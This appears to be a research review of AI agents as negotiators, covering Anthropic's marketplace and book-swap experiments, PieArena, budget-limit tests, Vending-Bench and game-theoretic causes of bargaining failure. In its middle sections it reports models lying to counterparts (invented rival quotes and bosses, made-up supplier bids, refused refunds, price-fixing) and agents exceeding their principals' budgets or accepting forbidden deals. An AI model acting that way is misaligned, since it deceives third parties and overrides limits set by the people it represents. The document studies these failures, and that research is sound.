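| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of an item that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price as seller, allowing for the item and the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price as buyer, allowing for the item and the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
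| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The $3.64 comes from only 44 items, and the buyer's model could differ between the two sales. The estimates of $2.68 and $2.45 are a better guide because they use all 782 deals in the four markets and account for both sides' models. They are 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05.

In the most striking example, an Opus agent selling a broken folding bike asked $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled at $65. When Haiku sold the same bike for the same person to the same buyer, it got $38. Even the Opus agent could probably have got more by opening higher, because the buyer's agent had said in its advertisement that it could spend up to $100.

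A gap of $27 is far from typical, and some of the other raw figures also overstate the difference. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. Adjusting for the item sold reduces the estimate by more than half, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the agents were selling.

Even the adjusted estimates may be somewhat too high, because Opus was assigned at random but the deals were not. Anthropic points out that if Opus agents were better at finding eager buyers, their higher prices partly reflect that search. This hardly matters to a principal, since finding eager buyers is part of an agent's job, but it does matter when comparing these results with benchmarks, most of which assign the counterpart and test only the haggling.

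The experiment also cannot show that any particular benchmark predicts success in a market, because it compared only two models and almost any test of general ability would rank Opus above Haiku. Testing a benchmark's predictions would require a market with many models, including some that bargain better or worse than their general ability suggests.

### A larger share of the same pie

In the adjusted estimates, giving the seller Opus instead of Haiku raises the price by $2.68, and giving the buyer Opus as well lowers it by $2.45, which leaves the price 23 cents higher than when both used Haiku. The price advantage is therefore value claiming, where one side gains at the other's expense, and it largely disappears when both sides have the better model.

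The extra deals could be value creation, since each one presumably moves an item to somebody who wants it more. Two extra deals is a large difference, because the average participant took part in only five to six per market (782 deals across four markets, with two parties to each). But Opus agents may have reached buyers first and made sales that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The market that counted, where everyone had Opus, closed 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. This comparison is rough because one of those three was also all-Opus, but it gives no sign that better agents increased the total amount of trade. Anthropic did not run an all-Haiku market, which would have tested this directly.

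If the gain comes mostly from having a better agent than the other side, unequal access to good models becomes a bigger worry. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. According to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, she expects agents to give skilled negotiation to people who could never afford a professional, but warns that inequality will grow if the strongest models go mainly to wealthy users.

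### Did the losers notice?

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 meant a fair deal. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

How much the two averages show depends on what the ends of the scale meant. If they meant "unfair to me" and "unfair to the other person", a Haiku user who felt cheated would have moved the Haiku average away from 4. If they meant "unfair to the buyer" and "unfair to the seller", the ratings could cancel out. For example, an Opus agent that sold for too much in one deal and bought for too little in the next would get one rating above 4 and one below, which could average to 4.

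The rankings are easier to interpret. Participants saw what they would have bought and sold in each of the four markets and ranked the results from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. The difference isn't statistically significant, but even if 61% of all users preferred their Opus result, as 17 of these 28 did, a survey of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in six.

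The data show that many people can look at both results and prefer the one with worse prices, but not that people are indifferent between the models. A loss of about $2.50 per deal comes to perhaps $14 over five or six deals, and someone who got the lamp they wanted may reasonably care more about the lamp.

A customer outside the experiment would be less likely to notice, because she would see only one result. She would know that her bike sold for $38, but not that another agent could have got $65 from the same buyer. Her satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well her agent did on price. Detecting the loss requires comparing her agent's prices with those other agents get for similar goods.

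### Did tough instructions help?

Some participants asked for a hard bargainer, while others wanted their colleagues to think of them as nice. Claude read the interviews and identified who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers who had done so got about $6 more per item than other sellers, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking price, the estimated advantage was about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference also well within the range of chance.

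Anthropic infers that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models, because the researchers assigned models at random but participants chose their own instructions. People who ask for a tough agent may also own different things or value them differently. The estimate for buyers is also imprecise. Its p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of about $4 in either direction, so aggressive instructions could save buyers as much as Opus did. Anthropic also notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that prompting strategies affect how well people's agents perform.

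The agents did follow instructions about style. One participant, Rowan, asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it played the part, wiping away tears as it bargained for the folding bike. A request for toughness may have failed to change prices because Claude already bargained about as hard as was useful among colleagues, or because an agent can sound tough without holding out for a better price.

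### Knowing what the principal wants

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had correctly inferred what kind of snowboard he liked, but not that he had no use for a second one. Better bargaining would not have made the purchase useful to him.

Most benchmarks cannot detect this kind of error, because they give the agent its principal's preferences as a table of points. Even in Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, where buyers had to work out what a contract was worth, they had the figures they needed. A real principal describes their preferences incompletely and may not have thought about what a second-choice deal would be worth.

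Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) examined the two abilities separately. Employees in six offices (201 people, according to Loupia) each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to each other, haggled and arranged swaps. Participants also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare each person's ranking with the one their agent had inferred.

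The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, and guessing would put half of them, or 22.5, in the right order on average. The agents got about 27 right. Subtracting the share of wrong pairs from the share of right ones gives 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect match. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but the agents still got nearly two pairs in five wrong. The measure also counts every pair equally, although a person who will take home one book cares much more about the top of the list than the bottom.

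Suppose a reader would rank a thriller first and a history of Rome fourth, but her agent ranks the history first. If the agent bargains perfectly, she gets her fourth choice. A weaker bargainer that knew her real ranking might have got her the thriller or her second choice. Training the first agent to negotiate better would not help her, but having it ask her one more question in the chat might.

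The agents traded well given what they knew, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what they didn't know about the people they represented. Zhang and colleagues also separated missing information from poor use of it, but in their study the agent lacked facts about the counterpart. An agent can learn about its own principal much more easily, because the principal has every reason to answer honestly.

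The balance could differ in other markets. Taste in books is hard to summarise in five minutes, and a straight swap leaves little to haggle over. A firm buying steel of a fixed grade can tell its agent nearly everything it wants, and the possible deals then differ mostly in price.

### The model against the instructions

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and instructions but keeping the books and the people's tastes the same. The researchers, rather than the participants, now decided which agents were told to be ruthless, which corrects the main weakness of the earlier comparison.

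The model again made more difference than the instructions. Loupia reports that using Opus instead of Haiku raised an agent's score by 0.12, while ruthless instead of cooperative instructions raised it by 0.02, a sixth as much. The score measures how high the book an agent obtained was in Claude's ranking for that person. Loupia doesn't give the ends of the scale, so the ratio is more informative than either number alone. If, for example, the last of ten books scored 0 and the first scored 1, each place would be worth 0.11. Opus would then gain its user about one place, and ruthless instructions less than a fifth of a place.

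When Claude's ranking agrees with the person's own on 61% of pairs of books, a book one place higher in Claude's ranking is, on average, roughly a third of a place higher in the person's. So a better model may get its user a book that looks clearly better to the agent but only slightly better to the user.

The small effect of ruthlessness is also partly due to the setting. A ruthless agent can push a sale price down dollar by dollar, but in a swap it can only refuse one book and hold out for another, and refusing may leave its principal with nothing better. The ratio of six also depends on which models and instructions the researchers chose. Opus and Haiku are far apart in Anthropic's range, and two closer models would presumably show a smaller gap.

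Both experiments used one company's own models and volunteers from its staff, who traded with colleagues for low stakes. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the first market especially competitive or adversarial. A landlord or car dealer would have more reason to exploit a weak agent, so the gap between models could be larger in ordinary commerce. It could also be smaller if sellers refuse to haggle.

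### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulation in which agents for consumers and agents for businesses find each other, ask questions, possibly negotiate, and complete transactions. It measures how much the participants gain overall and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. Because it is open source, other researchers can run the same market with any company's models, which would help show whether the advantage of stronger models is specific to Claude.

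However, the simulation can't confirm that people fail to notice a worse agent, because its consumers and businesses are synthetic. The consumers' preferences are part of the data, so the simulation also avoids the main obstacle in the book swap, which was finding out what a real person wants.

Anthropic cites Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who studied the effect of model size on negotiation and reached similar conclusions about the advantage of stronger models. A more recent test of shopping without bargaining had a similar result for the model but a different one for the instructions. In November 2026, Slobodan Manić of the publication No Hacks had nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google choose Christmas presents from invented catalogues. Many of the catalogues contained a fake bargain with a perfect rating, tens of thousands of reviews and a price that was a quarter or a fifth of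 normal.

*ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026) reports that the models chose the fake discount in 1,202 of the 3,240 trials that contained one. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose it in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in 216, or 60%. A Claude Sonnet model, from the middle of Anthropic's range, did almost as badly as Haiku at 57%, so a somewhat better model from the same company may not protect a shopper much.

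The models bought the fake 19% of the time when the user expressed no preference, 40% when the user asked for the best product, and 53% when the user asked for the best value for money. Instructions probably mattered more here than in the book swap because they changed what the agent was looking for, and a search for value turns up fake bargains. Telling an agent to be ruthless in the book swap changed how it pursued a book it had already decided to get.

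The shops were fictional and no money changed hands. Manić also ran the models without the safeguards that a company's own app might add, so 37% is not an estimate of how often real shopping agents get cheated. But the models described the offer as suspicious in 315 trials and bought it anyway in 137 of them. They asked the user a question in ten trials, but never about the price.

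## Do strong AI negotiators deceive or break their instructions?

Misleading the counterpart and disobeying the principal are different faults, and an agent can commit one without the other. It may lie to get a lower price, as its principal wants, or exceed its principal's budget while being honest with everyone.

### Silence, bluffs, lies and broken limits

Suppose a buyer's agent is allowed to pay up to $1,000 for a used piano. It can refuse to reveal that limit, which is *withholding*. It can claim that $800 is the most it would pay, which is a *bluff* about its own intentions. It can claim that another shop has offered the same piano for $750 when no such shop exists, which is a *falsehood* about the world. Or it can agree to pay $1,100, which *exceeds its limit* and harms the buyer it represents.

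Human negotiators generally accept withholding information, and many regard bluffing about a price as part of the game. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct apply only to lawyers, but they give a rough standard for judging AI agents. They forbid a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact to another party. Under the official comment to Rule 4.1, however, estimates of value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. That exception covers most bluffs about price, but an invented rival offer is hard to fit into it. Lawyers also have no general duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side. They may not settle on terms the client has refused, because that decision belongs to the client.

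### How PieArena counts lies

In PieArena, 13 language models released in 2025 bargained with each other over a job offer, a licence for an invention and a contractor's price. Zhu and colleagues then gave the transcripts to a judge model, GPT-5, together with the private instructions of both sides. The judge listed each statement that conflicted with those instructions in one of three ways:

- The agent invented a fact, person or rule and used it as leverage, such as a boss who had refused a discount.
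- It misstated its own private position, such as its budget or walk-away value.
- It misstated a fixed rule of the negotiation, such as a cap on bonuses.

Opinions, vague remarks about a tight budget and mistakes in arithmetic do not count as lies. The *lie rate* is the number of lies divided by the number of messages. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 39.9% is about 40 lies per 100 messages, and some messages may contain more than one lie.

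The lie rate includes statements that a lawyer would not call misconduct. For example, a buyer with a $1,000 limit who claims they would pay at most $800 would probably count as misstating a private position. A model with a high rate may be inventing rival quotes or mostly understating its budget, and a principal would find one much more worrying than the other.

### How reliable is the judge?

Zhu and colleagues ran eight judge models on the same negotiations and found that they often disagreed about lies. Their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people also counted the lies in 96 transcripts, and their counts correlated at 0.64. GPT-5's counts correlated at 0.755 with the two people's average, the highest of the eight judges. The correlation was 0.247 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.213 for DeepSeek-V3.

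That is a reasonable check on which transcripts contain more lies. It is weaker evidence for the rate of lying, because a judge that counted twice as many lies as people do could still correlate perfectly with them. The researchers also chose GPT-5 because it did best on these 96 transcripts, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

GPT-5 was also one of the contestants. The judges were not told which model's transcripts they were reading, but they may have recognised their own family's style. Judges from the GPT family counted about six more lies per 100 messages in the GPT models' transcripts than the other judges did, so GPT-5.2's rate of 33.9% may be a little too high. Grok and Claude judges were lenient towards their own families. Excluding all same-family judgments moved no model by more than two places in the ranking by lie rate.

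### Skill and lying side by side

The skill estimates below come from the shares of surplus that the models won against each other, with Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed at zero. Reputation is a second judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how suitable the agent would be for repeat business. The last column shows how often the agent correctly calculated the final deal's value to itself in the two multi-issue games. Figures marked ≈ are weighted averages of a model's results in the price game and the multi-issue games.

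| Model | Skill | Lie rate | Reputation | Correct arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 22.6% | 0.641 | 99.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 18.2% | 0.605 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 33.9% | 0.644 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | ≈19% | 0.595 | 12.0% |
| Grok 3 | 0.00 | 16.1% | 0.591 | 15.3% |
| Grok 4 | −0.01 | 11.3% | 0.612 | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.02 | 39.9% | 0.637 | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.04 | 26.8% | 0.632 | 83.0% |
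| GPT-4.1 | −0.07 | 32.9% | ≈0.626 | 5.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | −0.18 | ≈6% | 0.564 | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.27 | 31.7% | 0.618 | 80.0% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | −0.28 | ≈20% | 0.575 | 95.8% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | −0.36 | 22.6% | 0.566 | 44.8% |

The rank correlation between skill and lie rate is −0.07, which is practically zero. (PieArena doesn't report this correlation or the others in this subsection, which are calculated from its tables.) With 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Skill scores have a margin of error of about ±0.09, so the order of the seven models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-4.1 is mostly noise. The models also aren't independent, since four come from xAI, with lie rates from 6% to 18%, and four from OpenAI.

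The direction of the relationship also varied by game. When the agents haggled over a single price, the better negotiators tended to lie less, with a correlation of about −0.45. In the two games with several issues, they tended to lie slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.21. Neither correlation would be statistically significant, because with 13 models the threshold is roughly 0.56 in either direction.

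Reputation has a much clearer relationship with lying. Models that lied more had better reputations, with a rank correlation of about 0.72. Gemini 3 Pro lied most and had the third-highest reputation. This is probably because the reputation judge had access only to the conversation. Its rules required a low integrity score for clear deception, but it could not identify a false budget without the private instructions. Real counterparts don't have those instructions either, at least until the truth comes out, so their ratings are a poor way to find agents that lie well.

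### Does lying win a larger share?

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether lying was linked to a larger share of the pie within individual negotiations. They analysed 3,270 deals from the multi-issue games and adjusted for which models were playing. An agent that told one more lie per message than its counterpart got an extra 3.23 percentage points of the total pie on average. A gap that large is unusual, and a gap of one standard deviation went with an extra 1.86 points.

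This is consistent with the near-zero correlation between models, because the adjusted analysis mostly compares negotiations in which a model lied more than usual with others in which the same model lied less. It still doesn't show that the lies produced the gain, since an agent that happens to bargain hard may both invent more excuses and concede less. The analysis also includes only deals that benefited both sides, so it leaves out any deal lost because a lie drove the counterpart away.

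Instructions can change how honest a model is without making it a better negotiator. In a second round of tests, Zhu and colleagues had each model privately track the other side's priorities and plan its next message, and advised it to open strongly and give reasons to make its position more credible. GPT-4.1's lie rate rose from 32.9% to 45.7%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 26.8% to 19.1%. In the price game, GPT-4.1's lie rate rose from 37.6% to 62.1%, but its share of the pie fell from 52.0% to 46.4%. Its opponents had the same planning aid, so their improvement may account for some of that fall, but GPT-4.1 still got less than half the pie despite lying more.

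The scenario matters at least as much. OpenAI's o4-mini told 6.4 lies per 100 messages in the multi-issue games and 46.8 when haggling over a price, which put it among the most honest models in the first setting and the least honest in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3 to 50.4. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent arguing over one number has little to say except things nobody can check, such as its costs, its deadline or another quote. The scoring rule may also raise the rate, because it counts any claim missing from the instructions as invented. An agent that must explain its price but has been given no reasons for it can stay vague or make something up. Gemini 3 Pro, however, lied less in the price game, with 24.0 lies per 100 messages compared with 47.9 in the multi-issue games.

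The judge could also account for part of the association, because it read the whole conversation and may have examined a tough negotiator's claims more closely than those of an agent that gave in. A cleaner test would randomly instruct the same model to be truthful or to bluff. The closest result comes from NegotiationArena, where feigned desperation worked against GPT-4. This shows that deception can improve an agent's outcome when the counterpart treats it as true, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may be less susceptible.

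### Disobedience or bad arithmetic?

PieArena's measure of compliance with instructions mainly checks format. Each agent had to report the final deal in a fixed structure that software could read. Most models did so nearly every time, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 68.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 61.9%. These two often added explanations around an otherwise correct report. Such formatting errors could be a nuisance in a real purchasing system, but the measure doesn't test whether an agent respects its principal's wishes.

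Accepting a deal worse than walking away is more serious. Nine of the 13 models avoided this at least 99% of the time. The exceptions were Grok 3 (98.0%), GPT-4.1 (97.8%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (97.5%) and ERNIE 4.5 (95.0%), the four models with the worst arithmetic. In the price game, where an agent only has to compare two numbers, three of these four never accepted a bad deal and ERNIE did so in less than 1% of cases. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these models are too eager to close a deal. Miscalculation explains the pattern at least as well. Liang and Xu's supply-chain buyers made a similar mistake when they overestimated their revenue.

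The high compliance rates also depend on which models were included in the main experiment. Beforehand, Zhu and colleagues gave 232 working models a negotiation in which no acceptable deal existed, because the buyer and seller had incompatible requirements for how a site would be used. Each model played both sides six times. Only 149 walked away every time. The other 83, more than a third, agreed at least once to something their instructions ruled out, and the researchers dropped them.

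### Spending more than the user has

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured breaches of a much simpler limit. A buyer's agent had a budget, a seller's agent knew what the product had cost, and the two could negotiate for up to 30 rounds. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, across a set of 50 electronic devices, vehicles and properties. The buyer's budget was set at five levels, from 20% above the retail price down to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest level, no price could both fit the budget and cover the seller's cost.

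| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The weakest negotiators broke their limits most often, but o3, which got the best prices overall, still exceeded its budget several times as often as GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3. The averages understate the problem for people with little money, because all the breaches came from the three budgets below the retail price. If each budget counts equally, o3's rate at those three was about 4.6%. Sellers did worst when no deal should have happened, and Qwen2.5 7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of those cases.

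Some of these breaches may be GPT-4o's errors in reading the conversations. It decided whether the buyer had accepted and at what price, so it could count a polite but ambiguous reply as a purchase. Newer models have done better where offers are binding or follow a strict format, as in TERMS-Bench.

An agent can also fail its principal by being too open. Buyers in this study had instructions to keep their budget private unless disclosure was necessary, but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. The seller then aimed for that figure, and some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, although GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models did not. Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found that the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller for buyers with the largest budgets than for those with the smallest. Part of that gap arises because a buyer with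 a small budget can accept only a large discount. But the transcripts with disclosed budgets show a real fault, and an agent with this fault could still get full marks on a test of honesty alone.

### Lies in a simulated business

An agent that runs a business for months has more chances to deceive, and more people to deceive. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, looks up products and checks its money, while a second agent does physical work such as stocking the machine and collecting cash. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and uses an average over five runs as its main score. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that each model starts with $500 and is judged only on its final bank balance.

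A score based only on money leaves the agent free to treat customers and suppliers badly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, earned more than its rivals and avoided paying refunds. Claude World, an unofficial site, says the model told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it was also buying from competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%. A real supplier could have checked the order volume in its own sales records, so the same lie might fail outside the simulation.

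Deception did not steadily rise or fall across later Claude models. Andon Labs, which runs the test, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also lied about paying refunds or used similar tactics, but that Opus 4.8 had dropped all of these except price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 then told a supplier about a cheaper quote that did not exist. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while making up supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both can be true, since a model may be honest with its users in most tasks and still deceive a supplier when its only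 goal is profit.

Opus 4.8 behaved better and scored worse, but this does not establish that the lies earned the money. Andon Labs suggests that Opus 4.8 may have done poorly at the highest effort setting because it lost information about earlier events. It used about five times as many reasoning tokens at that setting as Opus 4.7 did, so it had to compress its memory more than twice as often. Opus 4.8 also did poorly on Blueprint-Bench 2, another of the company's tests.

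Head-to-head contests give further reason for doubt. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reported in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman has an obvious interest in this account, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. TechFeed reports that in a July contest between three models, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000. The balances alone don't show how honestly Sol dealt with its suppliers and customers.

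## Why can competent bargainers still fail to agree?

Many of the failed negotiations described so far had simple causes, such as bad arithmetic or a misread message. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, but even negotiators who make none may fail to reach a worthwhile deal. Economists and political scientists have found several reasons for this.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly and both sides would do better to agree at once on whatever the fighting would have settled. The same puzzle applies to lawsuits that go to trial. Suppose one firm sues another for $100,000, each has an even chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $20,000. The plaintiff can expect to gain $30,000 from a trial and the defendant can expect to lose $70,000, so any settlement between those figures is better for both.

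In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks the same question about future AI systems with general intelligence. He defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than some other possible outcome. He separately treats conflicts that are costly for people but not for the AI systems involved.

### Claims that nobody can check

Fearon's first explanation is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has a reason to misrepresent them. Suppose half of all plaintiffs have a strong case, with an 80% chance of winning, and the other half have a weak one, with a 20% chance. After costs, plaintiffs with a strong case expect $60,000 from a trial and those with a weak case expect nothing. If the defendant paid $60,000 to everyone who claimed to have a strong case, plaintiffs with a weak case would claim to have one too.

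The defendant therefore does better by offering everyone $1,000. Weak plaintiffs accept, while strong ones go to trial and cost the defendant $100,000 each, so the defendant pays $50,500 on average. Half of the disputes end in a trial that wastes $40,000, although nobody has miscalculated. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem describes the same kind of loss in trade.

Simply telling the truth would not help, because a bluffer can say the same words. The plaintiff could support a claim by showing the decisive document, but some facts are hard to prove, such as how long a firm is prepared to fight.

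Two sides that share all their evidence may still fail to agree if they interpret it differently. If each firm believes it has an 80% chance of winning, the plaintiff will accept no less than $60,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $40,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives different starting beliefs as one reason even arbitrarily capable agents might make incompatible demands.

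### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides may know everything about each other and still fail to agree because one can't trust the other's promise. Suppose a part is worth $100,000 to a customer, and the supplier must first spend $50,000 on tools that have no other use. At a price of $75,000, both would gain $25,000. But once the supplier has bought the tools, the customer can cut its offer to $10,000, and the supplier will take that rather than nothing. A supplier who foresees this will refuse the job.

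An enforceable contract solves the supplier's problem, but states often have no court to enforce their agreements, which is why Fearon gives this explanation so much weight. For example, a rising power might promise not to exploit its future strength, but a weaker rival cannot hold it to that promise and may attack while it still can.

Fearon doubts that indivisible goods explain much bargaining failure, because the parties can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of failure. Two heirs who both want one painting could toss a coin for it, but only if each trusts the other to give up the painting after losing.

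### Commitments that collide

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause failure. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that intelligence and skill in debate are not always advantages in bargaining, because power often comes from limiting one's own choices. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he won't do it. If the seller knows this and would rather have $16,000 than no sale, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

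An agent can serve the same purpose. If a board authorises its agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the agent cannot offer more. An AI agent with a fixed limit is in a similar position, but the seller must believe the limit is real. In PieArena, models sometimes invented a boss who had refused a discount, so a counterpart has good reason to doubt such claims.

The tactic fails if the seller has already committed to $19,000. Schelling describes two people bargaining by letter who each sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives. Both are then bound to offers that rule out a sale.

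It can be reasonable to commit to a price even though doing so risks losing the deal. Suppose any price from $16,000 to $20,000 is acceptable to both sides. If neither commits, they settle at $18,000 and gain $2,000 each. If only the buyer commits to $17,000, or only the seller commits to $19,000, the side that commits gains $3,000 and the other gains $1,000. If both commit, there is no sale. In one equilibrium, each side commits half the time. Committing then gains an average of $1,500 (half of $3,000), and so does staying flexible (half of $1,000 plus half of $2,000), so neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. A quarter of the sales fail. The game also has equilibria in which only one side commits, but two strangers have no obvious way to decide which of them that will be.

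Later theory supports this concern. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes an earlier model by Crawford in which neither side knows how much the other would lose by abandoning its commitment. Disagreement is possible in that model, and is sometimes unavoidable when a large loss is unlikely. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, also by Dutta, uses a different model and finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. *Unobserved offers bargaining* finds that conflict can occur even when preferences are known, if one side sees the other's claim imperfectly, and that the risk increases as the claim is seen less accurately.

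### Two reasonable standards of fairness

Suppose two agents can choose option X, which gives the first agent 5 and the second agent 1, or option Y, which gives each agent 2. If they don't agree, both get 0. One agent wants the highest total payoff, so it insists on X, while the other wants equal payoffs and insists on Y. They both get 0, although each would have gained from either option.

A compromise may not be easy to find, because there are more than two respectable standards. If the agents may draw lots between X and Y, four well-known standards give four different answers:

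| Standard | Choice | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Always X | 5 and 1 |
| Largest product of gains (Nash) | X with probability 2/3 | 4 and 1.33 |
| Gains in proportion to each side's best possible gain (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | X with probability 6/11 | 3.64 and 1.45 |
| Equal gains | Always Y | 2 and 2 |

A payment between the agents can remove this conflict. If the payoffs are in dollars and the first agent can pay the second $2 after choosing X, each ends up with $3, so the total is as large as possible and is split equally. The problem therefore matters most where side payments are impossible or the two sides' gains have no common unit.

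*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) argues that the usual tests of cooperation miss this problem. Many resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player is tempted to take advantage of the other but both can see which outcome counts as cooperation. The paper defines a *bargaining problem* as a game with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently.

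Some bargaining problems have an obvious solution. If one option gives the two players 3 and 2 and the other gives them 2 and 3, a fair coin flip gives each player 2.5 on average and is the best choice by every impartial standard. Impartiality also rules out some extreme demands. If the choice is between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11, the second option is efficient, but it is not the better choice by any impartial standard. The hard cases are asymmetric ones such as X and Y, where there are reasonable arguments for more than one option.

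### What happened when separately trained agents met

Stastny and colleagues tested their argument with small learning programs in four games. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid picking up coins, are ordinary cooperation tests. The other two games were asymmetric bargaining problems. In one, the players repeatedly chose between an outcome that gave one player 4 and the other 1, and an outcome that gave each player 2. They got nothing if their choices differed.

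The last game was a new version of the Coin Game. Players could collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and these coins benefited one player more than the other. The other coins could be collected by one player alone. The pair earned the largest total by always collecting coins together, but a more equal result required the disadvantaged player to sometimes take a coin alone.

The experiments used two learning methods. The first, LOLA, adjusts a program's strategy while accounting for how the other program will learn from the change. The second, a form of tit-for-tat, learns one strategy that maximises a chosen standard of fairness and another that punishes the other program for departing from it. The standard was either the programs' total payoff or that total minus a penalty for inequality.

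In the ordinary cooperation tests, separately trained programs typically cooperated as well as programs that had trained together. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse when they shared a standard of fairness and much worse when they did not. In the simpler bargaining game, LOLA reached different efficient outcomes in different training runs, even though nobody had given it a standard. Two developers could therefore build incompatible agents without choosing a standard of fairness.

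The programs had full information about each other's payoffs, so private information cannot explain the failures. In the new Coin Game, bargaining failed partly because the tit-for-tat programs wrongly treated a different standard as cheating and punished it.

To address this, Stastny and colleagues built *norm-adaptive* programs that accept more than one standard. If such a program finds that its counterpart is following another acceptable standard, it picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. The table shows the results for separately trained tit-for-tat programs in the new Coin Game. A score of 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

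| One player accepts | Other accepts only the largest total | Other accepts only the less unequal result | Other accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only the less unequal result | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

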